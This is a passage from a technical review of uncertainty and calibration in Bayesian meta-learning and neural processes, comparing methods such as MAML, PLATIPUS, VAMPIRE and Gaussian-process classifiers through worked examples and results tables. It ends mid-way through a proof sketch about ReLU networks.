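The test tasks were ambiguous by design. The five positive images shared three attributes, for example a hat, an open mouth and a youthful face, and there were five negative images. A classifier that uses any two of the three attributes labels all ten images correctly, so there are three valid readings of the task. Finn and colleagues scored each method as follows:

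1. Sample 15 models for the task.
2. Assign each model to the reading whose target labels it predicts best.
3. Count the readings that received at least one model. This is the mode coverage, between 1 and 3.
4. Measure accuracy on those readings, using the models assigned to them.

They also computed the negative log-likelihood (NLL) across the readings. The results are averages over 100 test tasks.

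| Method | Accuracy | Mode coverage (max. 3) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 89.0 ± 1.8% | 1.00 | 0.73 ± 0.06 |
| MAML with added noise | 84.3 ± 1.6% | 1.89 ± 0.04 | 0.68 ± 0.05 |
| PLATIPUS, KL weight 0.05 | 88.3 ± 1.1% | 1.59 ± 0.03 | 0.67 ± 0.05 |
| PLATIPUS, KL weight 0.15 | 87.8 ± 1.0% | 1.94 ± 0.04 | 0.56 ± 0.04 |

The noisy version of MAML adds random noise to the gradient without learning a distribution. It covers almost as many readings as the better version of PLATIPUS, but is less accurate. Finn and colleagues explain that a highly random method gets good coverage and poor accuracy. If all 15 models guessed at random, each would be equally likely to be assigned to any of the three readings. A given reading would then be missed with probability (2/3)¹⁵, about 0.2%, and the average coverage would be 2.99, far above every method in the table.

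A correct posterior would also have a coverage of about 2.99. The ten images fit all three readings equally well, and meta-training gave little reason to prefer one pair of attributes to another, so each reading should have a probability of about one third. A coverage of 1.94 is low by comparison. If most samples in every task matched one reading and the rest were split evenly between the other two, it would correspond to probabilities of about 92%, 4% and 4%.

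Even full coverage would not show that the probabilities are right. Coverage is the same whether 15 models split 5, 5 and 5 among the three readings or 13, 1 and 1, but a user of the second set would conclude that one reading is about 87% likely.

The NLL is a better guide because it penalises a method for giving low probability to any of the readings. The figures look like averages per image, in which case a classifier that answered 50% every time would score ln 2, or 0.69. MAML does worse than that despite its 89% accuracy, because the accuracy counts only the reading it fits best, while the NLL also counts its confident errors on the other two. Noisy MAML and PLATIPUS with the smaller KL weight are hardly better than the 50% classifier, and only PLATIPUS with the larger weight is clearly better.

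### What the KL weight trades off

PLATIPUS's KL term compares the distribution of starting weights in meta-training, which has variance v, with the one for new tasks, which has variance σ². With σ² at its best value, v + D, where D is the average squared distance between the two means, the average KL term for one weight of the network simplifies to

½ ln(1 + D/v)

The KL term falls as v rises, so a larger KL weight favours more random starting weights, and σ² rises with v. The target loss favours less random starting weights, because very random ones adapt into worse classifiers. Raising the KL weight from 0.05 to 0.15 increased coverage from 1.59 to 1.94 and lowered accuracy by half a point, which is within the margin of error.

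Researchers set the balance between the two by tuning, which requires ambiguous tasks whose valid explanations are known. Finn and colleagues had 19 attribute combinations for this purpose. In most applications, nobody has listed the valid explanations in advance.

### Completing an image from a few pixels

In a similar test for neural processes, each task is an image, the context set is some of its pixels, and the model fills in the rest. Naderiparizi, Chiu and colleagues argued in *Uncertainty in Neural Processes* (2020) that most work had aimed for sharp completions from many pixels and neglected completions from only a few. For example, a few pixels of a handwritten digit might rule out 1, 5 and 6. A good model should then produce sharp images of every remaining digit, and additional pixels should narrow the choice until only the handwriting style is uncertain.

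Given few pixels, the standard latent neural process produced varied but blurry images, and the standard attentive version produced images that were neither realistic nor varied.

The uncertainty of the latent models shrank, as it should, when they were given more context. Naderiparizi and colleagues measured the entropy of q(z | C), the distribution of z given the context set, and found that it fell steadily as pixels were added, even for context sets larger than any in training, which had fewer than 200 pixels. Pixels chosen for being informative reduced the entropy much faster than random ones, so the entropy depended on which pixels were in the context set as well as how many.

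A plain average of the codes still carries indirect evidence of the number of context points, even though averaging discards the count itself. As random pixels accumulate, their average code moves towards the average for the whole image, so a small classifier could estimate the number of pixels from the pooled code alone. The information is lost completely only in special cases, such as when the context points are exact repeats of one point.

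Max pooling makes this easier to learn. It takes the largest value of each component across the codes instead of the average, so a new pixel can raise a component but never lower it. The network only has to learn that larger values mean less uncertainty. With averaging, a new pixel can move the pooled code in any direction, so the relation between the code and uncertainty is more complicated. This explanation is plausible, but Naderiparizi and colleagues did not prove it.

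They also replaced the single Gaussian for z with a mixture, drawing an auxiliary random variable first and then z from a Gaussian that depends on it. A mixture can have one peak for each digit that is still possible. With max pooling and the mixture together, the completed digits looked sharper and more varied.

The results support max pooling more than the mixture. On held-out digits, the average log-likelihood was 1.07 with max pooling and a single Gaussian, 0.99 with max pooling and the mixture, 0.96 with averaging and 0.55 for the attentive model. The order was the same on photographs of faces, but the differences between the first three were within the reported variation. The inception score is high when a separate classifier recognises each image with confidence and the recognised classes vary. Max pooling raised this score considerably when few pixels were given, while the mixture's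 effect was unclear. Neither measure shows whether each digit appears as often as it should given those pixels, and Naderiparizi and colleagues call measuring calibration in this setting an open problem.

Their results also support the view that the attentive model's samples lack variety because its attention path bypasses z. Adding a path that bypasses z to a neural process without attention also reduced the variety of its images. When these models could set their own noise level, they tended to learn a large noise variance for each pixel and a narrow distribution for z. Uncertainty about which digit the image shows then appears as noise in separate pixels, which doesn't show the alternative digits.

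### When the latent variable carries no information

In the extreme case, called posterior collapse, the encoder maps every context set to the same distribution of z. Jučas and Raman (2025), in *Social Processes*, produced and removed this collapse in a controlled experiment. Their models forecast how people in a conversation will move and speak, and each group is a task.

The experiment used artificial head movements over 20 time steps. In a sweeping glance, the head turns back and forth throughout, while in a fixating glance it stops for the last six steps. The model received the first ten steps, which are identical for both types, and a context set of complete glances from the same group. It had to forecast the remaining steps using a single number for z.

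When every context set mixed both types of glance, z collapsed and the model forecast an average of the two futures, a movement found in neither type. When each context set contained only one type, z did not collapse. Its distribution was centred on about 0.25 for sweeping glances and about 1.75 for fixating glances, and the forecasts were almost perfect.

In the mixed case, however, the collapse of z was arguably the right result. All the forecasts for a group share one z, and each group contained both types of glance, so no value of z could indicate which type came next. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because even someone who knew the group perfectly would be unsure about the next glance. The problem was that the model could only output a single Gaussian at each time step. A Gaussian has one peak, so the model could not forecast "stop or continue" and predicted something in between.

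The separated case has a weakness too. When Jučas and Raman set z to values between 0.25 and 1.75, the model forecast head movements that slowed down partway, which never happened in the training data. This doesn't matter when the context set makes the type obvious. But if the type were ambiguous, a Gaussian wide enough to include both values would put much of its probability on the unrealistic glances between them, which is the argument for using a mixture over z.

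Forecasts could also lack variety when z did not collapse. In another artificial dataset, five people stood in a circle, and the next speaker was randomly either the person to the left or the person to the right of the last one. Different context sets led to different values of z, but the model always forecast nearly the same checkerboard of probabilities.

### Tests with a known answer

The tests so far have no correct posterior to compare with, except where symmetry supplies one. *Neural Bridge Processes* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that does. The task shifts a smooth random curve up or down by 3 and subtracts from the context values their average, so they show the curve's shape but not the direction of the shift. The correct posterior has two equally probable versions of the curve, 6 apart. A model that predicts their average has a squared error of 9 and places its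 curve where the true one almost never lies.

Xu and colleagues tested two diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, guided by the context set. Such models can produce distributions of any shape. Each model recovered both versions of the curve in every training run, but the researchers did not report whether the samples were split evenly between them. Their general protocol also estimates likelihood by fitting one Gaussian to the samples, which can't distinguish two separate peaks from one broad one.

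Even on the ordinary task of modelling functions drawn from a Gaussian process, the standard deviation of the samples was 20% to 41% larger than that of the exact posterior. Sampling is also slow. Completing one small face image took 1.84 seconds with the standard diffusion model and 0.012 seconds with a latent neural process.

Other work infers the task parameters φ directly. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) includes a regression problem in which the posterior over the two coefficients has several separate pieces. A normalising flow, a network that smoothly reshapes a Gaussian into another distribution, reproduced these pieces. It took 0.82 seconds per task, compared with 2.76 for a conventional sampling method. However, the posteriors are compared in a plot, which would not reveal moderate errors in the weight of each piece.

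Networks that take the context set directly as input, such as prior-data fitted networks, have been tested more exactly. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a transformer trained on several families of tasks closely tracked the exact Bayesian prediction, which averages over the families. With enough examples, it approached a predictor that was given the right family. But those tests measured the error of the average prediction, not the probability of each family.

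Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) measured that probability in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*. Their design extends one from *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), which also used problems with a known posterior. Each task is a one-to-one mapping from a set of 16 symbols to itself. Half the tasks use a swapping rule, in which the symbols form pairs and each maps to its partner. The other half use a mapping chosen at random from all one-to-one mappings. The network sees some input–output pairs and predicts the next output.

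One can compute the correct probabilities by counting the possible rules. Suppose the network has seen 3 → 9 and 5 → 2. The probability of a swapping rule is then 55%, little more than at the start. If the network next sees 9 → 3, that probability rises to 95%, because a swapping rule made this example certain, while a random rule gives it only a 1 in 14 chance. The predictions of a small transformer with 2.8 million parameters implied almost exactly these probabilities. The table gives its average error for several pairs of rules.

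| Competing rules | Symbols | Average error in the probability of a rule type |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps or any one-to-one rule | Numbers | 0.004 |
| Swaps or any one-to-one rule | Relabelled for each task | 0.003 |
| Swaps or cycles of three | Either | 0.001 |
| Shifts (add a constant) or any one-to-one rule | Numbers | 0.04 |
| Shifts or any one-to-one rule | Relabelled for each task | 0.92 |
| Multiply and add, or any one-to-one rule | Numbers | 0.87 |

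The result for swaps and cycles of three is less impressive than it looks, because one well-chosen pair is enough to answer the question, after which most of the correct probabilities are 0 or 1. The swaps in the first two rows are better evidence because the probability there rises gradually.

The network failed on the tasks in the last two rows, even though it had trained on exactly these kinds of task. In the relabelled shift problem, each task came with a legend giving the order of the symbols. After three pairs that fit a shift, the correct forecast gives one symbol a probability above 99%. The network instead spread its forecast over the 13 unused symbols, as it should if shifts were impossible. A network 112 times larger was no better. Dalal and colleagues found that a network could learn to read the legend perfectly, but one that had to combine the legend with addition was right only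 18.6% of the time. A larger network did not help with the multiply-and-add rules either, though Dalal and colleagues did not try the changes to training that had sped up learning of the shifts.

They also tested general language models from 2024 and 2025 on the swapping rules. The average error in the probability ranged from 0.18 for GPT-4o to 0.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison with the small transformer is rough, because these models had not been trained on such tasks and the estimates came from only the five most probable answers or from 20 samples.

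## Are their probabilities calibrated on tasks like the training tasks?

Tests like the one with swapping rules work only on designed tasks whose correct probabilities can be computed. On real data, one can still check whether the predictions a model makes with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The experiments in this section mostly do this on new tasks of the same kind as the training tasks, such as distinguishing new kinds of animal in photographs from the same collection. This is the easiest case, because the learned prior suits the new tasks.

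### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for a classifier is the expected calibration error (ECE). The confidence of a prediction is the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts. One groups predictions of similar confidence into bins, often 20 of them, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. With n_b of the N predictions in bin b,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

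The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin.

Suppose a two-class model makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 of them with a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of these are right, an accuracy of 0.8. It makes the other 40 with a confidence of 0.6, and 24 are right, an accuracy of 0.6. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0. The ECE weights each gap by its share of the predictions, so it is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The MCE is the largest gap, 0.1.

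Neither score measures how well a model separates the classes. If a model gives every class a probability of 20% on balanced five-way tasks, its ECE is zero, but it is useless. Two other scores depend on both qualities. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct class. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability of an outcome and what happened, coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better for both. Here are the scores for the 100 predictions, before and after someone corrects the overconfident ones from 0.9 to 0.8:

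| Score | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.060 | 0 |
| MCE | 0.100 | 0 |
| NLL | 0.596 | 0.569 |
| Brier score | 0.198 | 0.192 |

The correction removes all of the calibration error but lowers the NLL by only about 5%. The rest of the NLL remains because the model's probabilities don't distinguish its wrong predictions from its correct ones.

For numerical outcomes, interval coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. It checks calibration at one level at a time, such as 95%. A regression version of ECE checks many levels. For each level p, it compares p with the share of outcomes that fall below the forecast's p-th quantile. *PACOH* (2020), a paper on Bayesian meta-learning, averages the absolute gaps, while other papers square them. A forecast that has no spread and is too high as often as it is too low scores 0.25 on the absolute version, so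 a score close to 0.25 is very poor.

### What pooling tasks can hide

Suppose a model makes every prediction with a confidence of 0.7. Half the predictions come from easy tasks, where 90% are right, and half from hard tasks, where 50% are right. The overall accuracy is 0.7, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. A doctor using the model on a hard task would still find half of its predictions wrong.

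Computing the ECE for each task and then averaging, as *Bayesian Evidential Learning for Few-Shot Classification* (2022) does, gives 0.2 and makes the problem visible. However, a task often has only 75 target images, and small bins produce gaps between confidence and accuracy by chance. A perfectly calibrated model with 75 predictions spread evenly over ten bins between 0.5 and 1 would have an average ECE of about 0.1. Pooling thousands of tasks removes this noise. Several of the image results below are under 0.01, which is possible only with pooling, so they don't measure how calibration varies from task to task.

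The spread of a Bayesian model's predictions could help to separate easy tasks from hard ones. If its sampled models agree on the easy tasks and disagree on the hard ones, we can group the predictions made at 0.7 by the amount of disagreement, and accuracy will differ between the groups. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a check of this kind, called epistemic calibration, which requires predictions with the same average probability to be right equally often, however much the sampled models disagree.

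The condition is stricter than ordinary calibration, but it doesn't test whether the sampled predictions disagree by the right amount. Doubling each prediction's distance from the average would leave the average unchanged, and the condition would still hold. A model could therefore meet the condition and still badly overestimate how much it would learn from another label.

### VAMPIRE and its rivals

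Nguyen and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the MAML family in 2019. They retrained five methods on *mini*ImageNet with the same network and the same number of gradient steps, and kept each method's other settings at their published values. The Bayesian methods averaged 10 sampled models, except Bayesian MAML, which averaged 8 copies. They tested the methods on 15,504 five-way, one-shot tasks, one for every possible choice of five classes from the 20 test classes.

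| Method | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.041 | 0.124 |
| PLATIPUS | 0.032 | 0.108 |
| Bayesian MAML | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| Ravi and Beatson's method | 0.026 | 0.058 |
| VAMPIRE | 0.008 | 0.038 |

All four Bayesian methods had lower calibration errors than MAML, and VAMPIRE's lead was well outside the reported intervals of 0.002 to 0.006. Those intervals are too narrow for predicting performance on new classes, because every task draws on the same 20 classes and each class appears in a quarter of the tasks. MAML's confidence was also off by only about four points on average, probably because its outer loss already penalises confident errors on target images. The gain can be larger elsewhere. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026), the ECE was 0.64 without the Bayesian treatment and 0.39 with it.

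Nguyen and colleagues also tested regression on 1,000 tasks from the mixed family of lines and sine waves. VAMPIRE was better calibrated than Bayesian MAML and Ravi and Beatson's method, and about as well calibrated as PLATIPUS. The ranking by mean squared error was quite different, with Bayesian MAML at 1.12, PLATIPUS at 1.86, MAML at 1.96 and VAMPIRE at 2.24. These figures average the squared errors of the individual sampled models, so they include the variance of the samples as well as the error of their mean, and a method with more spread scores worse even when the spread is correct.

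PLATIPUS did poorly on the same family in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Deep Few-Shot Meta Learning* (2023), which introduces NIW-Meta. NIW-Meta treats all the network's weights as random and, during training, also treats the mean and covariance of their prior as uncertain. With five context points per task, the regression calibration error was 0.267 for PLATIPUS, no better than for a forecast with no spread, and 0.173 for NIW-Meta. Even 0.173 is what an unbiased Gaussian forecast would score if its standard deviation were about four times too small or too large. Both methods used a final layer fitted by an exact formula, unlike the original PLATIPUS, so the result may not carry over to the version that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

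### The 2023 comparison

Ke, Cao and colleagues (2023) made a wider comparison in *Revisiting Logistic-softmax Likelihood in Bayesian Meta-learning for Few-shot Classification*. They measured calibration on 3,000 five-way, five-shot tasks from *mini*ImageNet and 3,000 from CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. Most of the figures for earlier methods come from *Bayesian Few-Shot Classification with One-vs-Each Pólya-Gamma Augmented Gaussian Processes* (Snell and Zemel, 2020). Snell and Zemel had to train the rival methods themselves to compare their uncertainty.

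Several of the methods are Gaussian process classifiers. A network extracts features from each image, and a Gaussian process gives the image a score for each class, with similar scores for images that have similar features. Softmax, the standard formula for turning these scores into probabilities, makes exact inference impossible, so each method replaces it with something more convenient. Training can maximize either the probability of all the labels in a task (the marginal likelihood) or only the probability of the target labels given the context set (the predictive likelihood).

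| Method | ECE, birds | ECE, *mini*ImageNet | Accuracy, birds | Accuracy, *mini*ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MAML family** | | | | |
| Bayesian MAML | 0.018 | 0.027 | 72.9% | 62.6% |
| Bayesian MAML, chaser loss | 0.047 | 0.010 | 71.2% | 59.2% |
| **Gaussian processes** | | | | |
| Deep kernel transfer | 0.187 | 0.287 | 77.7% | 62.9% |
| Logistic-softmax, marginal | 0.371 | 0.277 | 74.6% | 59.9% |
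| Logistic-softmax, predictive | 0.024 | 0.026 | 78.1% | 66.0% |
| One-vs-each, marginal | 0.026 | 0.026 | 77.4% | 64.6% |
| One-vs-each, predictive | 0.005 | 0.008 | 79.1% | 67.1% |
| Logistic-softmax with temperature, marginal | 0.005 | 0.009 | 79.1% | 63.8% |
| Logistic-softmax with temperature, predictive | 0.018 | 0.025 | 77.0% | 60.9% |
| **Non-Bayesian** | | | | |
| Matching networks | 0.023 | 0.019 | 75.1% | 62.7% |
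| Prototypical networks | 0.034 | 0.035 | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| Relation networks | 0.438 | 0.330 | 78.2% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.187 | 0.368 | 68.4% | 60.5% |

Bayesian MAML is well calibrated here, but so are matching networks, which classify a new image by its similarity to the context images and use no posterior. The chaser loss improved Bayesian MAML's calibration on one dataset and worsened it on the other. The comparison can't show whether Bayesian MAML improves on MAML, because Snell and Zemel only quoted MAML's accuracy from an earlier paper and did not retrain the model.

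The Gaussian process rows show that Bayesian inference alone does not ensure calibration. The same logistic-softmax model has an ECE of 0.371 or 0.024 on birds, depending on the training objective. Snell and Zemel found that with five classes and random scores, the model's formula rarely gives any class a probability above 0.4, so the model starts out underconfident. Ke and colleagues divide the scores by a temperature of 0.2 or 0.5 before applying the formula, which raises the model's confidence. With that change, training on the marginal likelihood gave an ECE of 0.005.

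Some of the large errors may be artefacts. Ke and colleagues tune a temperature for each method on validation tasks before scoring, which should remove most uniform over- or underconfidence. Relation networks were right on 78% of the bird images, so an ECE of 0.438 means that their average confidence was about 34%. A lower temperature would have raised it, which suggests that the tuning did not work for this method. Deep kernel transfer and fine-tuning also have the same ECE and the same MCE on birds, so one method's values may have been copied from the other's by mistake.

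MCE can be high even when ECE is low, because a single sparse bin can determine the MCE. The logistic-softmax model with a temperature and the predictive objective had an ECE of 0.018 on birds but an MCE of 0.223.

### How much of the gain is Bayesian?

Temperature scaling improves calibration with little computation. It divides a classifier's scores by a number T, chosen on validation tasks, before turning them into probabilities. The predicted class never changes, so accuracy stays the same. In the example with 100 predictions, T = 1.58 turns 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.6 into about 0.56, and lowers the ECE from 0.06 to about 0.015. But temperature scaling doesn't help with the easy and hard tasks, because it moves every two-class prediction made at 0.7 to the same new value.

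*Shallow Bayesian Meta Learning for Real-World Few-Shot Recognition* (2021) separates the effect of temperature from that of Bayesian averaging. Its method, MetaQDA, keeps a pretrained image network fixed and models the features of each class as a Gaussian. Meta-training learns a prior over the Gaussians' means and covariances, and the posterior for a new task has an exact formula. One version predicts with the most probable means and covariances, and the other averages over the posterior. The table gives the ECE on *mini*ImageNet in percentage points and includes NIW-Meta, whose paper tested it in the same way.

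| Image network and method | 1-shot | 1-shot, with temperature | 5-shot | 5-shot, with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, linear classifier | 8.5 | 3.6 | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| Small, MetaQDA, most probable clouds | 8.0 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| Small, MetaQDA, averaged | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Small, NIW-Meta | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Large, linear classifier | 33.2 | 4.9 | 36.8 | 2.3 |
| Large, MetaQDA, most probable clouds | 31.2 | 3.9 | 17.4 | 0.9 |
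| Large, MetaQDA, averaged | 30.7 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 0.7 |
| Large, NIW-Meta | 10.8 | 2.0 | 7.1 | 0.7 |

With the small network, averaging over the clouds roughly halved the calibration error in the one-shot test, but temperature scaling alone reduced it by more. With the large network, averaging made almost no difference, while temperature scaling removed about seven eighths of the error. After temperature scaling, averaging still reduced the error by about half a point to a point in the one-shot tests. Making all the weights random, as NIW-Meta does, helped considerably more than averaging over the last layer, although the difference was below one point after temperature scaling.

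The MetaQDA paper also reports that training the same classifier with MAML gave an ECE of 52.8 on one-shot tasks with the small network, compared with 8.0 for the Bayesian version. The 8.0 comes from using only the most probable clouds, so averaging doesn't explain the difference. The 52.8 is also doubtful. The MAML classifier was right 54.3% of the time, so complete certainty in every answer would have given an ECE of only 45.7. A higher ECE is possible only if the classifier was right less often when it was more confident.

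Another alternative is an ensemble, which averages the predictions of separately trained models. If three of five models give a class a probability of 0.9 and two give it 0.1, the average is 0.58. The averaged prediction is never more confident than its members are on average, so averaging helps when the members are overconfident but can produce underconfident predictions when they are calibrated. Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Ke and colleagues included an ensemble of MAML models. Kim and colleagues compared Bayesian MAML with such ensembles on accuracy but not on calibration. Much of Bayesian MAML's calibration may therefore come simply from averaging several networks.

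### Training for calibration

A training loss can include calibration directly. ECE is unsuitable for gradient descent because it jumps when a prediction moves between bins, but *Meta-Calibration* (2021) uses a smooth version of it to train ordinary classifiers. The paper reports that all the methods it tested performed more similarly after temperature scaling. On one text dataset, a standard classifier had an ECE of 2.9% after this scaling, compared with 3.4% and 4.6% for the two versions of the new method. The paper argues for the method on the grounds that users cannot always recalibrate a model after deployment.

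Iwata and Kumagai (2023), in *Meta-Learning to Calibrate Gaussian Processes with Deep Kernels for Regression Uncertainty Estimation*, apply the idea to few-shot regression. For each task, their method works as follows:

1. A shared network turns the inputs into features, and a Gaussian process produces a Gaussian forecast from the context set.
2. For each context point, the method finds the forecast probability of a value below the observed one. If the forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
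3. It builds a smooth rising curve from these probabilities, which converts stated probabilities into corrected ones.
4. It mixes the corrected and uncorrected forecasts, with a weight learned across tasks.

Meta-training then minimises a weighted sum of the squared error and the regression calibration error on the target points. Using the same few points for the forecast and the correction would normally lead to overfitting, but the outer loss measures calibration on the separate target points, so training favours forecasts and corrections that generalise.

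The tests of the method used climate data from 100 km squares of North America, pupils' exam scores from different schools, and weekly product sales. The table gives the calibration error with 10 context points. The "deep-kernel GP" is a similar Gaussian process trained to maximise the likelihood of the target points instead.

| Dataset | Direct calibration | Deep-kernel GP | Neural process |
|---|---|---|---|
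| Heat and moisture | 0.111 | 0.139 | 0.125 |
| Temperature | 0.106 | 0.123 | 0.086 |
| Exam scores | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.060 |
| Purchases (Tafeng) | 0.094 | 0.184 | 0.164 |
| Sales | 0.073 | 0.110 | 0.075 |

This version of the score uses nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and a forecast with no spread scores about 0.22. With 30 target points per task, a perfect forecast with independent errors would score about 0.06 by chance, so all three methods are about as well calibrated on exam scores as the test can measure. The direct method has a large advantage on the Tafeng purchases, but its squared error there was higher (1.82 against 1.67), and the dataset had only 13 tasks. The neural process, which is also trained on the likelihood, nearly matched the direct method on sales and was better on temperature.

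On the heat and moisture data, the average of squared error and calibration error was 0.184 for the likelihood-trained Gaussian process, 0.176 with the new loss alone, and 0.167 with both the new loss and the correction curve, so the loss and the curve contributed about equally. A low calibration error has limited value on its own, because a forecast that ignored the input and always gave the task's overall distribution of outcomes would also score well. Iwata and Kumagai leave calibration for individual inputs to future work.

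### Language models

The largest Bayesian meta-learner with published calibration results is Zhang and colleagues' low-rank method for language models. They took tasks from CrossFit and UnifiedQA, two collections of text datasets, and tested on 15 new classification tasks after five gradient steps on each. Their baselines included ordinary LoRA, trained either on shuffled examples from all tasks or on one task at a time, and Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML that moves the shared weights towards the weights fitted to each task. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B.

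| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 26.1% | 0.458 |
| LoRA, all tasks shuffled | 71.6% | 0.318 |
| LoRA, one task at a time | 74.5% | 0.288 |
| Reptile | 73.0% | 0.278 |
| Bayesian meta-learning | 75.2% | 0.262 |
| LoRA, with examples in the prompt | 71.0% | 0.301 |
| Reptile, with examples in the prompt | 74.2% | 0.279 |
| Bayesian meta-learning, with examples in the prompt | 77.4% | 0.241 |

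The Bayesian method is the best calibrated, but Reptile, which is not Bayesian, achieves most of the same improvement over shuffled LoRA. The Bayesian method's remaining advantage over Reptile is 0.016 without examples in the prompt and 0.038 with them. This advantage may come from training with random weights, which acts as a regulariser. It cannot come from averaging over models, since Zhang and colleagues predict with only one sample of the weights.

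An ECE of 0.26 is poor compared with the image experiments, though most of those used a tuned temperature and Zhang and colleagues' baselines did not. Overconfidence alone is unlikely to explain it, because a model with 75.2% accuracy that was certain of every answer would have an ECE of only 0.248. Either the fine-tuned model gives too little probability to many correct answers, or the figure includes gaps between confidence and accuracy that arise by chance in small groups of predictions.

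The advantage was also uneven on harder tests, where the training and test tasks differed more in kind. The Bayesian version of Llama3 had an ECE of 0.237 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, against 0.242 for Reptile, and 0.413 on recognising paraphrases, against 0.404. On multiple-choice knowledge questions its ECE was 0.275, about the same as the pretrained model's 0.276. On a set of legal tasks with examples in the prompt, it was worse calibrated than both alternatives (0.285 against 0.261 and 0.265), but the Bayesian version of Qwen2 was the best calibrated, at 0.246.

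Calibration depended more on the weight β of the KL term than on the choice between Reptile and the Bayesian method. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.262 at β = 10⁻⁸ but 0.395 at both β = 1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, extreme values that also lowered accuracy.

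## What happens when a new task or input is unlike the training data?

Most of the tests in the last section used new tasks that resembled the training tasks. In practice, an input can be unusual even when the task is familiar, as when a doctor wants a forecast for ten years from now but the patient's records cover only two years. The task can also be unusual, as when a model trained on heart disease has to predict a lung disease.

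The straight-line family, y = φx + noise, shows why the difference matters. With the prior N(0, 4) and a context point at (1, 2), the prediction has a standard deviation of 2.86 at x = 3 and 9 at x = 10, so the model becomes less certain farther from the context point, as it should. But an unusual slope doesn't make it less certain, because the width of its posterior depends on the prior and the x values of the context points, not their y values.

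For classification, *Meta-learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Density Estimation in Latent Space* (2022) aims to tell whether a new example belongs to one of the classes in the context set or to none of them. This would not show whether the whole task is unfamiliar.

The distinction between familiar and unfamiliar tasks is also unclear. Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, point out that most few-shot image benchmarks already test unfamiliar tasks, because the test classes never appear in training. They found that methods that do better on these benchmarks may do significantly worse when training and test tasks come from the same distribution.

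### A prior that is too narrow

Suppose most training tasks had shallow slopes, so meta-training estimated the prior over slopes as N(0, 0.25). The new task has a slope of 2, and the model observes the point (1, 2), which lies exactly on the true line. The posterior precision is 4 + 1 = 5, and the posterior mean of the slope is 2/5 = 0.4. At x = 3, the model predicts 1.2, while the true mean is 6.

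| Prior for the slope | Prediction at x = 3 | Standard deviation | 95% interval | True outcomes inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 0.25) | 1.2 | 1.67 | −2.1 to 4.5 | 6% |
| N(0, 4) | 4.8 | 2.86 | −0.8 to 10.4 | Almost 100% |

As in the milder case with a prior variance of 1, the forecast is shifted and too confident, even though the inference is correct. More data corrects the error slowly. After ten observations at x = 1 that average 2, the prediction is 4.3, and the interval still contains only 79% of the true outcomes.

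Networks that amortise inference can make a further error on data outside the range of their training. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library for amortised inference, warns that their output there may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) compares such a network with a slower sampling method that computes each posterior afresh. On simulated reaction times from psychology experiments, the two nearly agreed. They disagreed considerably when the data also contained occasional slow responses from mind wandering, which the training simulator left out. The network's posteriors could still look legitimate, so inspecting them is not a reliable way to detect the error.

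### From everyday objects to birds

Ke and colleagues also tested classifiers on unfamiliar tasks by training them on *mini*ImageNet, which contains many kinds of object, and then having them distinguish bird species using five examples of each. Accuracy fell for every method below, from 62.6% to 51.4% for Bayesian MAML, but expected calibration error (ECE) changed less consistently.

| Method | ECE on *mini*ImageNet | ECE on birds | Accuracy on birds |
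|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian MAML | 0.027 | 0.048 | 51.4% |
| Bayesian MAML, chaser loss | 0.010 | 0.066 | 51.5% |
| Gaussian process, one-vs-each, predictive | 0.008 | 0.020 | 57.2% |
| Gaussian process, logistic-softmax with temperature, marginal | 0.009 | 0.007 | 55.7% |
| Matching networks | 0.019 | 0.030 | 50.7% |
| Prototypical networks | 0.035 | 0.009 | 52.2% |

Bayesian MAML with the chaser loss deteriorated most, and its largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin rose from 0.071 to 0.260. Prototypical networks, which have no posterior, became better calibrated. All these errors are small, but they too were measured after temperature tuning on validation tasks. If those tasks also showed birds, the tuning would have corrected some of the miscalibration, which a user who doesn't know that the tasks have changed couldn't do.

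### Predicting far beyond a patient's records

Hoffmann and Klein's *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* tests an unusual input in medicine, a date long after the patient's last record. Each person is a task. The context set contains the person's past brain scans with their dates and diagnostic categories (normal, mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease), and the model predicts the category of a new scan.

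One network turns each past scan and its category into a set of weights for the last layer of a second network, and the model averages these sets. The second network turns the new scan and its date into features and applies the averaged weights to them. Like a conditional neural process, the model needs no retraining for a new patient.

Hoffmann and Klein prove that this model, without a Bayesian step, becomes certain of a single category as the date moves away from the context set. They build on a 2019 theorem by Matthias Hein and colleagues about classifiers made of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. The argument goes as follows:

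1. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region the score of every class is a linear function of the input.
2. An input that moves far enough in one direction eventually stays in one region, so from then on every score rises or falls at a constant rate.
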